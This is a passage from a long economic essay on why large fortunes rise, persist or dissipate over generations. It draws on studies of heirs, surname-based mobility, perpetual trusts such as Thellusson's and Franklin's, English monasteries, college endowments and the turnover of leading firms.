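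### Homes, pensions and the fall in top shares

Piketty attributes the fall in top wealth shares after 1910 mainly to wars, the Depression and progressive taxes. Waldenström argues instead that the shares fell mainly because lower- and middle-class households built up wealth, mostly in homes and pension savings, while the fortunes of the rich did not shrink much.

The composition of wealth has changed. Around 1910, it consisted mainly of farm estates and businesses, which few people owned. In the Human Progress interview *The Rise of Wealth Equality in the West*, Waldenström says homeownership grew from 20 or 30 percent of the population to perhaps 60 or 70 percent during the 20th century. Longer lives gave people a reason to save for retirement. In a 2025 paper for the Dutch parliament, Waldenström puts housing and funded pensions at about three-quarters of private wealth in Western countries.

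Saving also seems to have contributed more to wealth growth than rising asset prices over the long run. The Independent Institute's review of Waldenström's book says that American wealth grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1890 and 2010, with 2.9 points coming from saving and 0.5 from capital gains. It also says that the wealth of the bottom 90 percent grew much faster than that of the top 1 percent between 1910 and 1980.

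The top share of wealth can fall a long way without any fall in top fortunes. Suppose the richest 1 percent own 60 of a country's 100 units of wealth, and total wealth then triples while their share drops to 22 percent, as it did in France between 1910 and 1970. The top group now owns 66 units, slightly more than before, while everyone else has gone from 40 units to 234. Over 60 years, the wealth of the other 99 percent has grown about 2.8 percentage points a year faster than that of the top 1 percent, a larger gap than the one that favoured the top in the previous century.

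Wars and taxes may still have been important despite this arithmetic. A group that earns several percent a year and is hardly any richer after 60 years must have lost or spent nearly all its returns. Taxes, inflation and wartime destruction could account for much of that, and without them the top group might have kept up with everyone else. Top shares fell both because ordinary wealth grew and because large fortunes stagnated, and we cannot tell from the two groups' totals what would have happened to either without taxes or war.

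Waldenström's strongest evidence is that wealth concentration in Europe has stayed low for decades after the wars, even though returns have exceeded growth. Temporary shocks alone can't easily explain this, but Europe has also kept taxes far above their 1910 level. The United States fits his account less well, because top wealth shares have risen there even though most families own homes. Saez and Zucman's finding that the bottom 90 percent stopped saving as mortgage debt grew suggests one reason. Owning a home does little to raise a family's share of wealth if the family borrows against any increase in the home's value.

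Wide ownership also depends on pay, because most people buy their homes and pensions out of wages. Suppose a country's wealth is worth six times its annual national income, wages make up 70 percent of that income, and ordinary households hold assets worth three times total annual wages. Their assets then equal 2.1 years of national income, or 35 percent of the country's wealth. If the labour share fell by half and the other two ratios stayed the same, they would own 17.5 percent.

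## Heirs: how family fortunes last or disappear

To stay rich, a family has to pass on its wealth each time an owner dies. Suppose a couple's fortune earns 5 percent a year after inflation and they spend 3 percent of it, so it grows by 2 percent a year. If each generation lasts 30 years and leaves two heirs, splitting the fortune equally halves each holding every 30 years, which is equivalent to shrinking by about 2.3 percent a year. Each heir's holding then falls by about 0.3 percent a year on average, while the family's total wealth still grows by 2 percent a year.

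If the economy also grows by 2 percent, the family keeps its share of total wealth, but after 90 years each of the eight great-grandchildren has only an eighth of that share. The table shows what one heir would own, in millions of dollars, under this budget and three variations.

| | After 30 years | 60 years | 90 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heirs | 91 | 82 | 74 |
| Two heirs, spending 4 percent | 67 | 45 | 31 |
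| Three heirs | 60 | 36 | 22 |
| One heir | 181 | 328 | 594 |

Marriage can reverse the division of an estate. If two heirs each marry someone who inherited the same amount as they did, each couple has as much as a sole heir would. Blanchet treats marriage between the wealthy as a separate influence on American wealth, but does not rank it among the main causes of the rise in top shares since the 1980s.

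Widows and widowers often inherit first, which delays the division of the fortune. Fortune (2026) reports that Altrata, a firm that collects data on wealthy people, expects billionaires to leave 6.6 trillion dollars to about 5,000 people over the next decade. About 2,000 of those people are spouses. The average inheritance would be 1.3 billion dollars.

Dividing a fortune can also lead heirs to spend too much. A couple with 100 million dollars can spend 3 million a year and still grow richer. If two heirs inherit 50 million each and both keep spending 3 million a year, they each spend 6 percent of their wealth, which is more than it earns. Giving away half the fortune once a generation takes another 2.3 percent a year. If an heir manages the money poorly and earns 1 percentage point less than the founder did, the fortune also grows 1 point more slowly each year.

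### Families on the Forbes 400

*The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) followed the families on the first *Forbes* list of the richest Americans, published in 1982. Only 34 of the original names were still on the list in 2014, but the average member was 62 in 1982, so many had died. Counting relatives with the same surname, 69 of the 297 original families remained, and they held 39 percent of the list's wealth.

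Those 69 families' wealth had grown 13-fold. Including an estimate for the families that dropped off, average growth was about 6-fold, or 5.9 percent a year. A portfolio of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds would have grown 28-fold, or 11 percent a year, if its owner had paid no tax and spent nothing. Arnott and colleagues call this 11 percent a return after inflation, but their stock market figures imply it is before inflation. They attribute the 5-point shortfall to spending, gifts, taxes and similar drains. Elsewhere they suppose that ten such drains cost 1 percent a year each, for a total about twice the shortfall in their data.

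They conclude that rich families generally get poorer once someone has built the fortune, but their figures since 1982 do not show this. Average income per person roughly quadrupled before inflation, and the average original family's wealth outgrew it by more than 1 percent a year, at least while the family was on the list. Many families fell off the list because the threshold rose so fast. It was 75 million dollars in 1982 and 1.5 billion in 2014, so a family that started at the threshold and multiplied its wealth by 15 would still have dropped off.

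The record of older fortunes is worse. When 120 Vanderbilt heirs met in 1973, none of them was a millionaire. The Rockefellers' wealth fell from nearly 2 million times average income per person in 1918 to 51,000 times in 2014, a drop of 97 percent, or about 3.6 percent a year. However, the 2014 figure covers only David Rockefeller, the last member of the family on the list, and leaves out hundreds of relatives. If 200 of them had 50 million dollars each, they would add 10 billion to his 3 billion, though none would be nearly rich enough to make the list. Even then, the family would have lost nearly nine-tenths of its wealth relative to average income.

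Zheng avoided this problem by using other records to follow households after they left the list, and found that incumbents' wealth grew at about the same rate as everyone's. On that evidence, the typical family on the list neither lost its fortune quickly nor pulled further ahead.

Deaths do little to slow the growth of the top group's share of wealth. Gomez (2023) reports in the supplement to *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* that about 1.6 percent of the richest American households died each year between 2010 and 2017. These deaths lowered the group's share of wealth by 0.9 percent a year, and heirs who entered the group added back 0.3 percent. Over the same period, the wealth of households already in the group grew faster than average wealth by 3.1 percent a year.

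In Gomez's figures for China, the wealth of about 50 of the richest billionaires grew by 9.1 percent a year, faster than that of their American counterparts but slower than Chinese wealth per person, which grew by 11.9 percent. The top group's share of wealth still rose by 1 percent a year, because newcomers with fast-growing fortunes replaced members who had fallen behind.

Turnover at the top of the Forbes 400 has slowed. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, grouped parents, spouses and children into dynasties and followed them from 1985 to 2020. The correlation between a dynasty's rank and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010, where 1 would mean that nobody changed places. The 50 richest dynasties' share of the wealth in the data rose from about 35 percent to almost 55 percent.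 They note that the early lists were probably less reliable, which would exaggerate early turnover. Korom, Lutter and Beckert (2017), in *The enduring importance of family wealth*, found that heirs were more likely than self-made entrepreneurs to stay on the list.

### What Swedish heirs do with the money

Most inheritances are far smaller. Nekoei and Seim (2021), in *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?*, used Swedish records on about 1.5 million people who had lost a parent. To isolate the effect of inheriting, they compared people born in the same year whose parents died at different times. The average heir received about 58,000 kronor, or 6,700 dollars, and half of it was gone after seven years.

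Heirs kept their inheritances almost intact if they were already among the richest 5 percent or if their inheritance was among the largest 5 percent. They were no more frugal than other heirs, since heirs in each group that Nekoei and Seim compared used between 13 and 16 percent of the inheritance each year to consume more or work less. Those with large inheritances paid for this out of returns, while the others ran down the inheritance itself. Wealthy heirs put more of their inheritance into property, shares and other financial assets, while the others left more in the bank.

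Nobody can withdraw 13 percent a year for long at ordinary returns. The wealth data end in 2007, after years of rising house prices, so wealthy heirs may have kept their capital partly because they inherited at a good time.

Before inheriting, the richest 1 percent of heirs owned 30 percent of all the heirs' wealth, but they received only 6 percent of the inheritances. Inheritance therefore initially lowered the top 1 percent's share of wealth by about 1.7 percentage points. Within a decade this effect had reversed, because less wealthy heirs had spent much of what they received.

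### Rare surnames in England

Few records cover individual families for more than two or three generations, so some researchers follow surnames instead. Clark and Cummins, in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012*, collected the wealth at death of 21,618 people with rare surnames, each held by 40 or fewer people in 1881. They classed a surname as rich, prosperous, average or poor by the wealth of its holders who died between 1858 and 1887. They treated everyone with the same surname as one large family, so they did not need to know who was whose child.

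Economists measure persistence with the intergenerational elasticity of wealth, which is the percentage by which a child's wealth rises, on average, when the father's wealth is 1 percent higher. Clark and Cummins found an elasticity between 0.43 and 0.50 among children they could match to their fathers, and about 0.74 for the rich and prosperous surname groups. The table shows how quickly a family with 100 times typical wealth would lose its lead at each elasticity.

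| Elasticity | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren | Next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 7 times | 2.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.74 | 30 times | 12 times | 6.5 times | 4 times |

Clark and Cummins explain the difference by dividing wealth into lasting family status and luck:

$$w_t = x_t + e_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = b\,x_t + u_t ,$$

where $w_t$ is the logarithm of a person's wealth relative to the average, $x_t$ is status and $e_t$ is luck, which children do not inherit. The number $b$ is the fraction of status that passes to the next generation, and $u_t$ is a random change in it. Very rich fathers have usually been lucky as well as privileged, so their children fall back quickly. In a group of several hundred people, good and bad luck roughly cancel out, and the group's average wealth follows status, which fades more slowly.

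Clark and Cummins estimate $b$ to be about 0.72. If status accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in wealth, the elasticity of wealth between father and child should be 0.6 × 0.72, or 0.43. Between grandfather and grandchild it should be 0.6 × 0.72², or 0.31, and they measured 0.29. For great-grandfathers, the model predicts 0.23, and they measured 0.26. Compounding the father-child elasticity would give only 0.18 for grandfathers and 0.08 for great-grandfathers, so the advantages of birth last longer than studies of two generations suggest.

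The main weakness of the surname method is that a group average can persist for reasons that have little to do with any one family. If people with rich surnames tend to share a religion, a region or a trade, their children may fall back toward that community's average instead of the country's. The 0.74 would then measure how slowly communities converge, while individual families within them rise and fall much faster. The results for grandfathers do not rule this out, because a grandfather's wealth also helps indicate which community a family belongs to. Clark and Cummins accept that racial, religious and national groups will show less mobility than individuals.

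Surname averages are also poor evidence about who owns most of the money. Clark and Cummins average the logarithms of wealth, which describes the typical holder of a name. If one of 40 cousins kept the whole fortune and the rest had little, the average would fall sharply even if the family's total had not changed.

Among people who died between 1858 and 1887, those with rich surnames had typical wealth nearly 190 times the national figure. Among those who died between 1999 and 2011, the multiple was a little under 4. The wealth of people with these surnames therefore grew roughly 3 percentage points a year more slowly than other people's over about 130 years. Some of the drop after the first generation was probably due to luck, since Clark and Cummins chose the names partly by that generation's wealth. From the second generation on, the difference in growth was about 2 points a year.

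These rates are fairly close to the 3.6 percent a year that Arnott and colleagues calculated the Rockefellers lost. The American and English studies seem to disagree mostly because they define success differently. Arnott and colleagues ask whether a family is still among the few hundred richest in the country, while Clark and Cummins ask whether it is still richer than average. A family whose lead drops from 190 times to 4 times fails the first test but passes the second.

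### Florence in 1427 and 2011

In the longest comparison, *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) matched people who lived in Florence in 1427 with residents who had the same surnames in 2011. They call the later residents pseudo-descendants, because a shared surname does not prove descent. The elasticity of earnings between the two dates is about 0.04, which means that if one family's ancestors earned ten times as much as another's, its members today earn about 10 percent more on average. The link is stronger for real estate and other real assets.

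Even this small effect is surprising, because an elasticity of 0.74 per generation would shrink to 0.002 over about 20 generations. For the effect to be 0.04, each generation would have to pass on about 85 percent of its advantage. Barone and Mocetti suggest that Florence had almost no social mobility before industrialization, and that grandparents and earlier ancestors may influence descendants independently of parents. According to VoxEU's *What's your (sur)name?*, people are also more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors, pharmacists or goldsmiths today if their pseudo-ancestors were.

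The method can only include surnames that still exist in the city, and poorer families may have been more likely to die out or move away. Barone and Mocetti report that their results hold up when they account for this selection and for the quality of the matches. Freschi (2024) studied the other end of society, the descendants of foundlings, and found surprising mobility, although they still had lower incomes in 2005 than a control group.

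### Staying above average without gaining share

A family can stay above average for centuries while its share of wealth falls the whole time. With an elasticity below 1, each generation keeps only part of the lead it inherits. The lead would hold steady only if the elasticity were 1 or something renewed the family's advantage in each generation. None of the English or Florentine estimates is close to 1, so they are evidence against dominance by old families, even though Clark and Cummins stress how much persists.

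Families may also pass on advantages other than money. The top rate of inheritance tax was about 4 percent for the first generation in the English data and averaged 69 percent for people who died between 1960 and 1993, yet surname groups converged no faster. If families pass on education, contacts and entry to good professions, their children can rebuild some of the wealth they don't inherit. These advantages can keep a family prosperous, but a good salary adds only a tiny percentage to a billion-dollar fortune.

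The evidence from surnames covers families that usually divided their property and let each heir decide what to do with it. A family that does neither might do better.

### Keeping a fortune together

Landed families often relied on primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits the estate. After four generations with two children each, the sole heir has 16 times as much as each heir would have after equal division, though at the expense of the younger children. An entail also fixed the line of heirs in advance. The current owner could live off the estate but not sell it or leave it to anyone else. This protected the family from a reckless heir but kept its wealth in land even when other investments paid better.

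A dynasty trust can protect shares and bonds in a similar way. Trustees own the assets and pay money to the heirs, who normally cannot spend the capital or lose it to creditors or in a divorce. If the trust earns 5 percent and pays out 3 percent, its capital keeps pace with an economy growing at 2 percent. If it pays out only 1 percent, its capital grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the economy, and its share of wealth slowly rises.

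Such a trust would need trustees who resist the heirs' demands for generations. Pressure to pay out more keeps building because each time the number of heirs doubles, the payment per heir halves unless the capital has grown enough to compensate. Taxes can also interrupt the growth. Senator Sanders's office (2023), in *Estate Tax Bill 2023*, accuses the Waltons, the family behind Walmart, of using trusts for decades to avoid estate and gift taxes. The bill would limit one tax exemption to heirs who are within two generations of the donor or were alive when the trust began.

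Very rich families may also set up a family office, a private firm that manages their money. An office that costs 3 million dollars a year takes 0.3 percent of a billion-dollar fortune annually. If ten heirs split the fortune equally and each hired a similar office, each would pay 3 percent of their share a year. Sharing one office therefore keeps some of the advantages of size after the fortune is divided. The office may also prevent some of the poor investment decisions that Arnott and colleagues blame for lost fortunes, although they also blame managers' and lawyers' fees.

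### Giving a fortune away

A large gift to charity can undo generations of accumulation. Arnott and colleagues point out that Bill Gates's heirs will be much less wealthy than he is, because he has announced he will give away most of his fortune. The seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, according to an October 2026 Fortune article on the company's plan to go public. They can give it away without losing their voting power.

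If someone gives away 80 percent of a fortune and the heirs' wealth then outgrows everyone else's by 2 percentage points a year, the heirs need about 80 years to regain the original share. A pledge doesn't reduce a fortune until the donor carries it out, and money given to a foundation still belongs to a single holder, with no heirs to divide it. A foundation that earns 5 percent a year and pays out 5 percent, roughly the minimum for most private foundations in the United States, stays the same size, so its share of wealth shrinks as the economy grows. If it earned the 8.8 percent that Piketty reports for the largest university endowments, it would grow by nearly 4 percent a year after its grants and gain share in an economy growing at 2 percent.

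## Taxes, seizure and laws against endless accumulation

Heirs can spend a fortune, divide it or give it away. Monasteries, colleges and trusts with strict rules avoid most of these losses, so they come closest to a pure test of compounding. Some lasted for centuries, but none came near owning everything. Governments and courts stopped several, though most had been growing slowly for a long time before that.

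### English monasteries

A medieval English landholder owed services to a lord, and the lord got the land back if the holder died without heirs. A monastery never died, so whenever land was given to the Church, some lord lost this future claim. Lawyers called such land mortmain, or "dead hand". The encyclopedia entry *Mortmain* traces the first restriction to the 1217 version of Magna Carta, after which religious houses needed permission from the Crown and the lord to receive land. Under the 1279 law reproduced in Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain*, the lord had a year to take back any land that passed into mortmain. If he did nothing, the lords above him and finally the king could take it. Kings later sold exemptions, so the law became partly a tax on the Church's growth.

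*The Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Peyton, 2020) cites estimates that monasteries held 5 to 16 percent of English land by the 1530s, and the whole Church perhaps a third. The monasteries' share was small for owners that had been compounding since the 11th and 12th centuries. If they had owned 1 percent of the land in 1086 and their holdings had grown 1 percentage point a year faster than other owners', they would have owned nearly half of it by 1536. Monks spent most of their rents on worship, buildings, food and alms. Their estates grew mainly through gifts, and by the 15th century donors preferred parish churches and colleges.

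Henry VIII had spent his inheritance on wars and broken with the Pope by the time his commissioners surveyed the Church's income in 1535. Parliament then condemned all monasteries with incomes under 200 pounds a year. According to Peyton, the Crown closed only about 30 percent of these in 1536, and some of the others paid to stay open. After rebellions in the north, royal officials pressed the large monasteries to surrender one by one, and by 1541 none were left.

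The seizures brought the Crown about 140,000 pounds a year, according to EBSCO's *Henry VIII Dissolves the Monasteries*. But the Crown sold most of the land within a few decades, mainly to nobles, officials and gentry, to pay for war with France. One of the commissioners, William Cavendish, used his purchases to found a landed dynasty that still exists.

### Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant banker, died in 1797 and left about 600,000 pounds in a trust that would reinvest all its income in land. It was to pay out nothing until his three sons and the six grandsons born or conceived before his death had all died. The fund would then go to the eldest male-line descendant of each son. According to the Scottish Law Commission, the lowest forecast at the time was over 19 million pounds after 70 years at 5 percent interest. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*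 (Sitkoff, 2005) gives a high estimate of 38.4 million.

Thellusson's family challenged the will and lost, but Parliament took up their complaint. One supporter of new legislation warned that so much property in one person's hands would endanger the state. The Accumulations Act of 1800, which passed by 50 votes to 3, let future trusts reinvest their income only during the giver's lifetime, for 21 years after the giver's death, or while certain heirs were children. It did not apply to Thellusson's trust.

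The forecasts were less alarming than they sounded, because a fund of 19 million pounds would have been less than half a percent of Britain's wealth in the 1850s. National income was then roughly 600 million pounds a year, and national wealth was perhaps seven times that.

When the last of the nine died in 1856, the estate was worth little more than half a million pounds. About 60 years of litigation had produced over 950 court orders and cost around 150,000 pounds. That averages only about 2,500 pounds a year, while the estate's income was close to 20,000 pounds a year when Thellusson died. This income was 3.3 percent of the fund, well below the 5 percent in the forecasts. Even at 3.3 percent, full reinvestment would have produced about 4 million pounds by 1856, so legal costs and a low yield explain only part of the shortfall. The rest of the income must have been lost in other ways or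 spent on land that fell in value.

Sitkoff concludes from such cases that the fear of accumulation was misplaced, because a trust can amass disproportionate wealth only if its investments outperform all others. But a trust that earns the same 5 percent return as everyone else still gains share if it reinvests all of it while they spend 3 percentage points of theirs. Sitkoff's practical points are stronger: trusts pay fees that ordinary owners avoid, the law long pushed trustees toward bonds and mortgages, and beneficiaries press for payments whenever trustees have any discretion.

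### Franklin's gifts and the Holdeen trusts

Benjamin Franklin left 1,000 pounds each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be lent at interest to young tradesmen. Carosa (2017), in *Ben Franklin Trusts*, reports that Franklin expected each fund to grow to 131,000 pounds after a century, a return of about 5 percent a year. Each city was then to spend 100,000 pounds and let the rest grow for another hundred years.

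By 1990, Franklin's fund in Boston held about 4.5 million dollars and his fund in Philadelphia about 2 million, according to Billy Penn (2023). Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, compares the combined 6.5 million with Franklin's forecast of 36 million. Carosa blames local politicians for much of the slow growth, first in Philadelphia and later in Boston. In 1958, Massachusetts passed a law to end Boston's fund early, which led to a court fight, according to Grunge's *Here's Who Inherited Benjamin Franklin's Money After He Died*.

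Boston's fund grew by about 3.5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, and Philadelphia's by about 3.1 percent. Adding back the planned spending after the first century would raise both rates by about 0.7 percentage points. The American economy grew by a little over 5 percent a year over the same two centuries, also before adjusting for inflation. Both funds lost most of their initial share of the country's wealth, and even the 5 percent Franklin hoped for would not quite have preserved it.

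Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, admired Franklin's plan and wanted to go much further. Between 1945 and 1955 he set up five trusts that were meant to last 500 to 1,000 years and eventually pay for the whole government of Pennsylvania, making taxes unnecessary. He put in $2.8 million, according to a newspaper report quoted in Mises Wire's *The Future of Freedom Fund*, and expected the total to reach quadrillions or more.

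The trusts were to pay a slowly rising part of their income to the Unitarian Universalist church. In one of the thousand-year trusts, the church's share would rise by a thousandth of the income each year, reaching half after 500 years and all of it at the end. With a 5 percent return, 1 dollar in such a trust would grow to about 72 billion dollars.

In the 1970s, the church went to court to claim all the income, arguing that the trusts would eventually end up with all the world's money. The trusts' payout rule would probably have prevented this. If the return was 5 percent a year after inflation and the economy grew by 2 percent, a thousand-year trust's share of wealth would grow for only 600 years, until it was paying out 60 percent of its income. The share would peak at about 8,100 times its starting value. Since 2.8 million dollars was about 1/400,000 of American household wealth in the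 early 1950s, the trusts' share would have peaked at around 2 percent.

A Philadelphia court struck down the Holdeen trusts' accumulation plan in 1977, and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania agreed in *Trust of Holdeen* (1979). It held that accumulating income for 500 or 1,000 years was unreasonable and against public policy. By one estimate, the trusts had grown to more than $12 million. The church then began to receive all the income, which was about $1 million a year according to Mises Wire's source.

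### The colleges that survived

Several Oxford and Cambridge colleges are older than the Dissolution, and some gained from it, since kings and bishops used property from closed monasteries to endow colleges. For *The Rate of Return on Real Estate*, Chambers, Spaenjers and Steiner (2021) collected over 50,000 yearly records of rents and costs between 1901 and 1983 from the archives of King's, Trinity, Christ Church and New College. The youngest of these colleges date from 1546.

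After inflation and costs, farmland returned about 4.5 percent a year and housing about 2.3 percent, with commercial property in between. Nearly all of the return came from rent. After inflation, the rent on a given property rose by 0.3 percent a year for farms and fell by 1 percent a year for housing. Upkeep and other costs took between a fifth and a third of the rent.

In an economy growing at 2 percent, a college could have spent 2.5 percent of the value of its farms each year and kept its share of wealth, but only 0.3 percent of the value of its houses. If it had spent all its net rents and its property had only kept up with inflation, its share would have fallen by about four-fifths over the 82 years. The colleges stayed rich, but with this property they had little chance of outgrowing everyone else unless they spent far less than a working college needs.

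These returns also bear on the gap between *r* and *g*. For the same period, Chambers and colleagues estimate a return on British housing less than half the 4.7 percent in the dataset Taylor helped build. They argue that earlier researchers mistook improvements in the quality of homes for gains to existing owners. Four colleges are a small sample, but they had professional advice and were free to sell land and charge market rents. If their experience was typical, the return on British housing was barely higher than the rate of economic growth.

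### War, revolution, collapse and plague

Scheidel (2017), in *The Great Leveler*, argues that violence and disease account for most of the large falls in inequality since the Stone Age, although the English Crown took the monasteries' land in peacetime. He names four causes: wars that mobilize whole populations, revolutions that transform society, the collapse of states, and deadly epidemics. Most wars did not cause such falls, because the winners took the losers' property. In Japan, a case of mass mobilization, the top 1 percent's share of income fell from about 20 percent in 1938 to about 6 percent in 1945. Epidemics raised wages by making workers scarce. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population in the 14th century, workers' pay rose and landowners' rents fell.

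Scheidel considers peaceful reform too weak to match these effects. Waldenström's evidence on homes and pensions directly challenges that view, because he attributes most of the 20th-century fall in top wealth shares to ordinary people's savings. Sweden is also hard for Scheidel to explain, since it stayed out of both world wars and still became far more equal. He answers that the threat of war pushed Sweden toward mobilization and high taxes too. That may be true, but if the threat of war counts as well as war itself, hardly any European country can show what would have happened in peacetime.

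In *Epidemics, Inequality, and Poverty in Preindustrial and Early Industrial Times*, Alfani (2022) finds that the Black Death reduced inequality but that later plagues in Italy mostly did not, including a severe one in 1630. One reason is that the Black Death split many estates among several heirs. Rich families then learned to use entails, which kept their property together when the next epidemic came.

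### How families recover

Sudden losses would matter less for long-run wealth shares if the families who suffered them soon regained their wealth. Two studies followed families after some of the most drastic losses on record.

Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, studied white families in the American South after the Civil War. Emancipation ended these families' legal claim to the people they had enslaved, whom slaveholders had counted as a large part of Southern wealth. They compared families that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of that wealth in slaves. Families with more of their wealth in slaves had lost much more by 1870. But by 1900 their sons had almost caught up with the other families' sons, and by 1940 their grandsons had caught up completely. Ager and colleagues think marriage and ties to other elite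 families helped more than inherited skills.

In China, the Communists took land from landlords and rich peasants around 1950, and the Cultural Revolution later closed schools and attacked the old elite. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) found that these campaigns wiped out most of the elite's advantage for a generation. But the grandchildren of the old elite now earn about 16 percent more than other people and have more schooling. Alesina and colleagues point to values and skills passed on within families and surviving ties among relatives as explanations.

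Neither study shows that a family regained its old share of wealth. The American one compares former slaveholders with other rich Southerners, and both groups had fallen behind the North. In the other study, an income 16 percent above average is far less than a great landlord had before the revolution. The results fit Clark and Cummins's finding that family status outlasts money, and they suggest that seizure removes a family's dominance more thoroughly than its privilege. An endowment has less to fall back on than a family does. The monks had no grandchildren to marry into other rich families, and the monasteries ended when the Crown took their land.

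### The arithmetic of rare seizure

Suppose a holder's wealth grows 1 percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, but the holder also has a 1 percent chance of losing everything each year. On average, the two effects cancel. After 300 years, about 95 percent of such holders would have lost everything, and the rest would each be about 20 times as rich, relative to everyone else, as they were at the start.

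| Yearly chance of total loss | Survive 100 years | 300 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 0.2% | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 13% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

The English monasteries suffered one total loss in about 450 years, which would suggest a risk of around 0.2 percent a year, although a single event is a poor basis for an estimate. A holder whose wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's takes 230 years to go from 1 percent of all wealth to half. With a 0.2 percent annual risk, the holder would have a good chance of lasting that long. With a 1 percent annual risk, the chance would be about one in ten.

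If seizures strike holders independently, one holder could still end up owning almost everything. Among a hundred holders who each face a 1 percent yearly risk of seizure, at least one would almost certainly survive for 300 years and could keep growing richer. But the Dissolution closed hundreds of monasteries within five years, and revolutions have ruined whole classes together. When many holders can lose their wealth at the same time, having many fast-growing holders gives little assurance that any will last.

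Regular taxes are more predictable. A wealth tax of 1 percent a year cancels a 1-point growth gap for every holder who pays it, without ruining anybody. Taxes at death can take more. The top American estate tax rate was 47 percent in 2005, according to Sitkoff, and paying that on a whole fortune every 30 years would cost about 2.1 percent a year. Families can use trusts to avoid much of this tax.

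### Whether size invites seizure

A holder's risk of seizure might also rise with its share of wealth. Suppose each additional 1 percent of all wealth it owned added 0.1 points to its yearly chance of losing everything. A holder with a 1-point advantage in yearly growth would then gain share, on average, only until it owned 10 percent of all wealth. If the risk kept rising at this rate, no plausible growth gap would lead to dominance.

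The cases give some support to this idea. The Accumulations Act passed partly because people feared concentrated property, and several American states copied it. In 1849, a Pennsylvania judge worried that an accumulating trust might "draw into its vortex all the property in the state". In France, the revolutionary government of 1793 let parents dispose freely of only a tenth of their property, partly to break up noble dynasties (Daunton 2021). By 1800, after the radicals had fallen, the fraction was back up to a quarter.

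Yet the targets were often small. Henry VIII began with the poorest monasteries, and he also closed the friaries, which owned almost nothing. The Thellusson and Holdeen trusts alarmed people because of how large they might become. Some restrictions had little to do with size. After independence, many American states banned charitable trusts. Gift Planning History's *The 1000-Year History of Charitable Trusts* (2019) attributes this partly to the old English statute, which put the Church of England in charge of supervising them.

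A better predictor may be whether anyone alive would gain from breaking up the fortune. A fund that pays nobody has many potential claimants and few people to defend it. Thellusson's children would have inherited his estate if the will had failed, and the Unitarian church got Holdeen's income by suing. In 1752, a Scottish court struck down a landowner's plan to reinvest his rents for 60 years, objecting that it would leave his heirs to starve so that later ones could be rich.

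Modern perpetual trusts have more political support, because they usually let trustees pay living beneficiaries and they bring fees to banks and lawyers. Sitkoff counts 20 American states that, after lobbying by local bankers and trust lawyers, had abolished the traditional limit on how long such trusts can last, and estimates that this drew about 100 billion dollars to those states by 2003. England has also relaxed its rules. According to HMRC's *Legal background to trusts & estates*, private trusts created there since April 2010 can reinvest their income for as long as they last, which the Scottish Law Commission puts at up to 125 years. Over 125 years, a growth gap of 2 percentage points would multiply a trust's share of wealth about 12-fold, if the trust starts small and the law doesn't change again.

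## New rivals: why leading firms and landed families were overtaken

A family or trust that protects its capital can still lose share when other people create new kinds of capital. Suppose two founders raise $10 million to start a company by giving their backers a fifth of the shares. If the company is later worth $10 billion, the founders own $8 billion and the backers $2 billion. An old family that buys shares at that point pays the full price and can expect only an ordinary return. The family is no poorer than before, but it owns a smaller share of total wealth.

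To keep pace, established wealthy families would have to back every such company early, in proportion to their wealth. Even that would not be enough. In the example, outside investors put up all the money but get only a fifth of the value, because good ideas and the people who can carry them out are scarcer than cash.

### How long firms stay at the top

The economist Alfred Marshall compared an industry to a forest that renews itself while its trees grow and die. As Gospel and Fiedler recount in *The long-run dynamics of big firms*, he later conceded that shareholder-owned companies might grow very large and survive better. The business historian Leslie Hannah followed the world's 100 largest industrial companies of 1912 until 1995. About half had disappeared by then, and only about a fifth were still among the 100 largest.

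American firms have a similar record. *Superstar Firms through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) compares *Fortune* magazine's lists of the largest manufacturing and mining companies in 1955 and 2018. Only 21 percent of the companies on the first list were still on the second, equivalent to losing about 2.5 percent of the remaining companies each year. The *Forbes* list of the richest Americans turned over faster, with 23 percent of the original families remaining after 32 years, although the two lists have different cutoffs.

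A company can also disappear without its owners losing anything. In an earlier version of the study, Ma, Pugsley and Zimmermann (2024) find that another 21 percent of the 1955 companies belonged to a company on the 2018 list, and 22 percent had been bought by foreign firms. Shareholders in a successful company usually sell at a good price, though others sell in distress, as when U.S. Steel bought National Steel out of bankruptcy. The turnover of firms therefore overstates the losses of shareholders, who could reinvest the proceeds.

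The largest industrial companies have nevertheless grown steadily older. Their median age was about 30 in 1917, 60 in 1955 and 100 in 2018, because companies founded between about 1880 and 1920 are especially common on the lists for all three years. But the companies from that period often differed from one list to the next. Of the 388 industrial firms on the 2018 list, 137 were founded in those four decades, and only 50 of them had been among the 388 largest in 1955. The other 87 were smaller firms throughout the first half of the twentieth century.

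Ma and colleagues explain this with a model in which large-scale production methods became much cheaper to adopt in the late 19th century. New firms could build themselves around these methods, while older ones were too rigid to change. The new firms became more efficient with experience, which gave them an edge over later entrants. Good and bad luck also kept changing how individual companies ranked.

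Experience seems not to have protected retailers and wholesalers in this way. Only nine of the 50 largest in America in the mid-1950s were still in the top 50 in 2018. Britain's largest industrial companies are also fairly young today, whereas Germany's resemble their American counterparts. A first-mover advantage can evidently last a century, but this depends on the industry and the country, and the advantage has belonged more to a generation of firms than to any single firm.

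### How newcomers catch up

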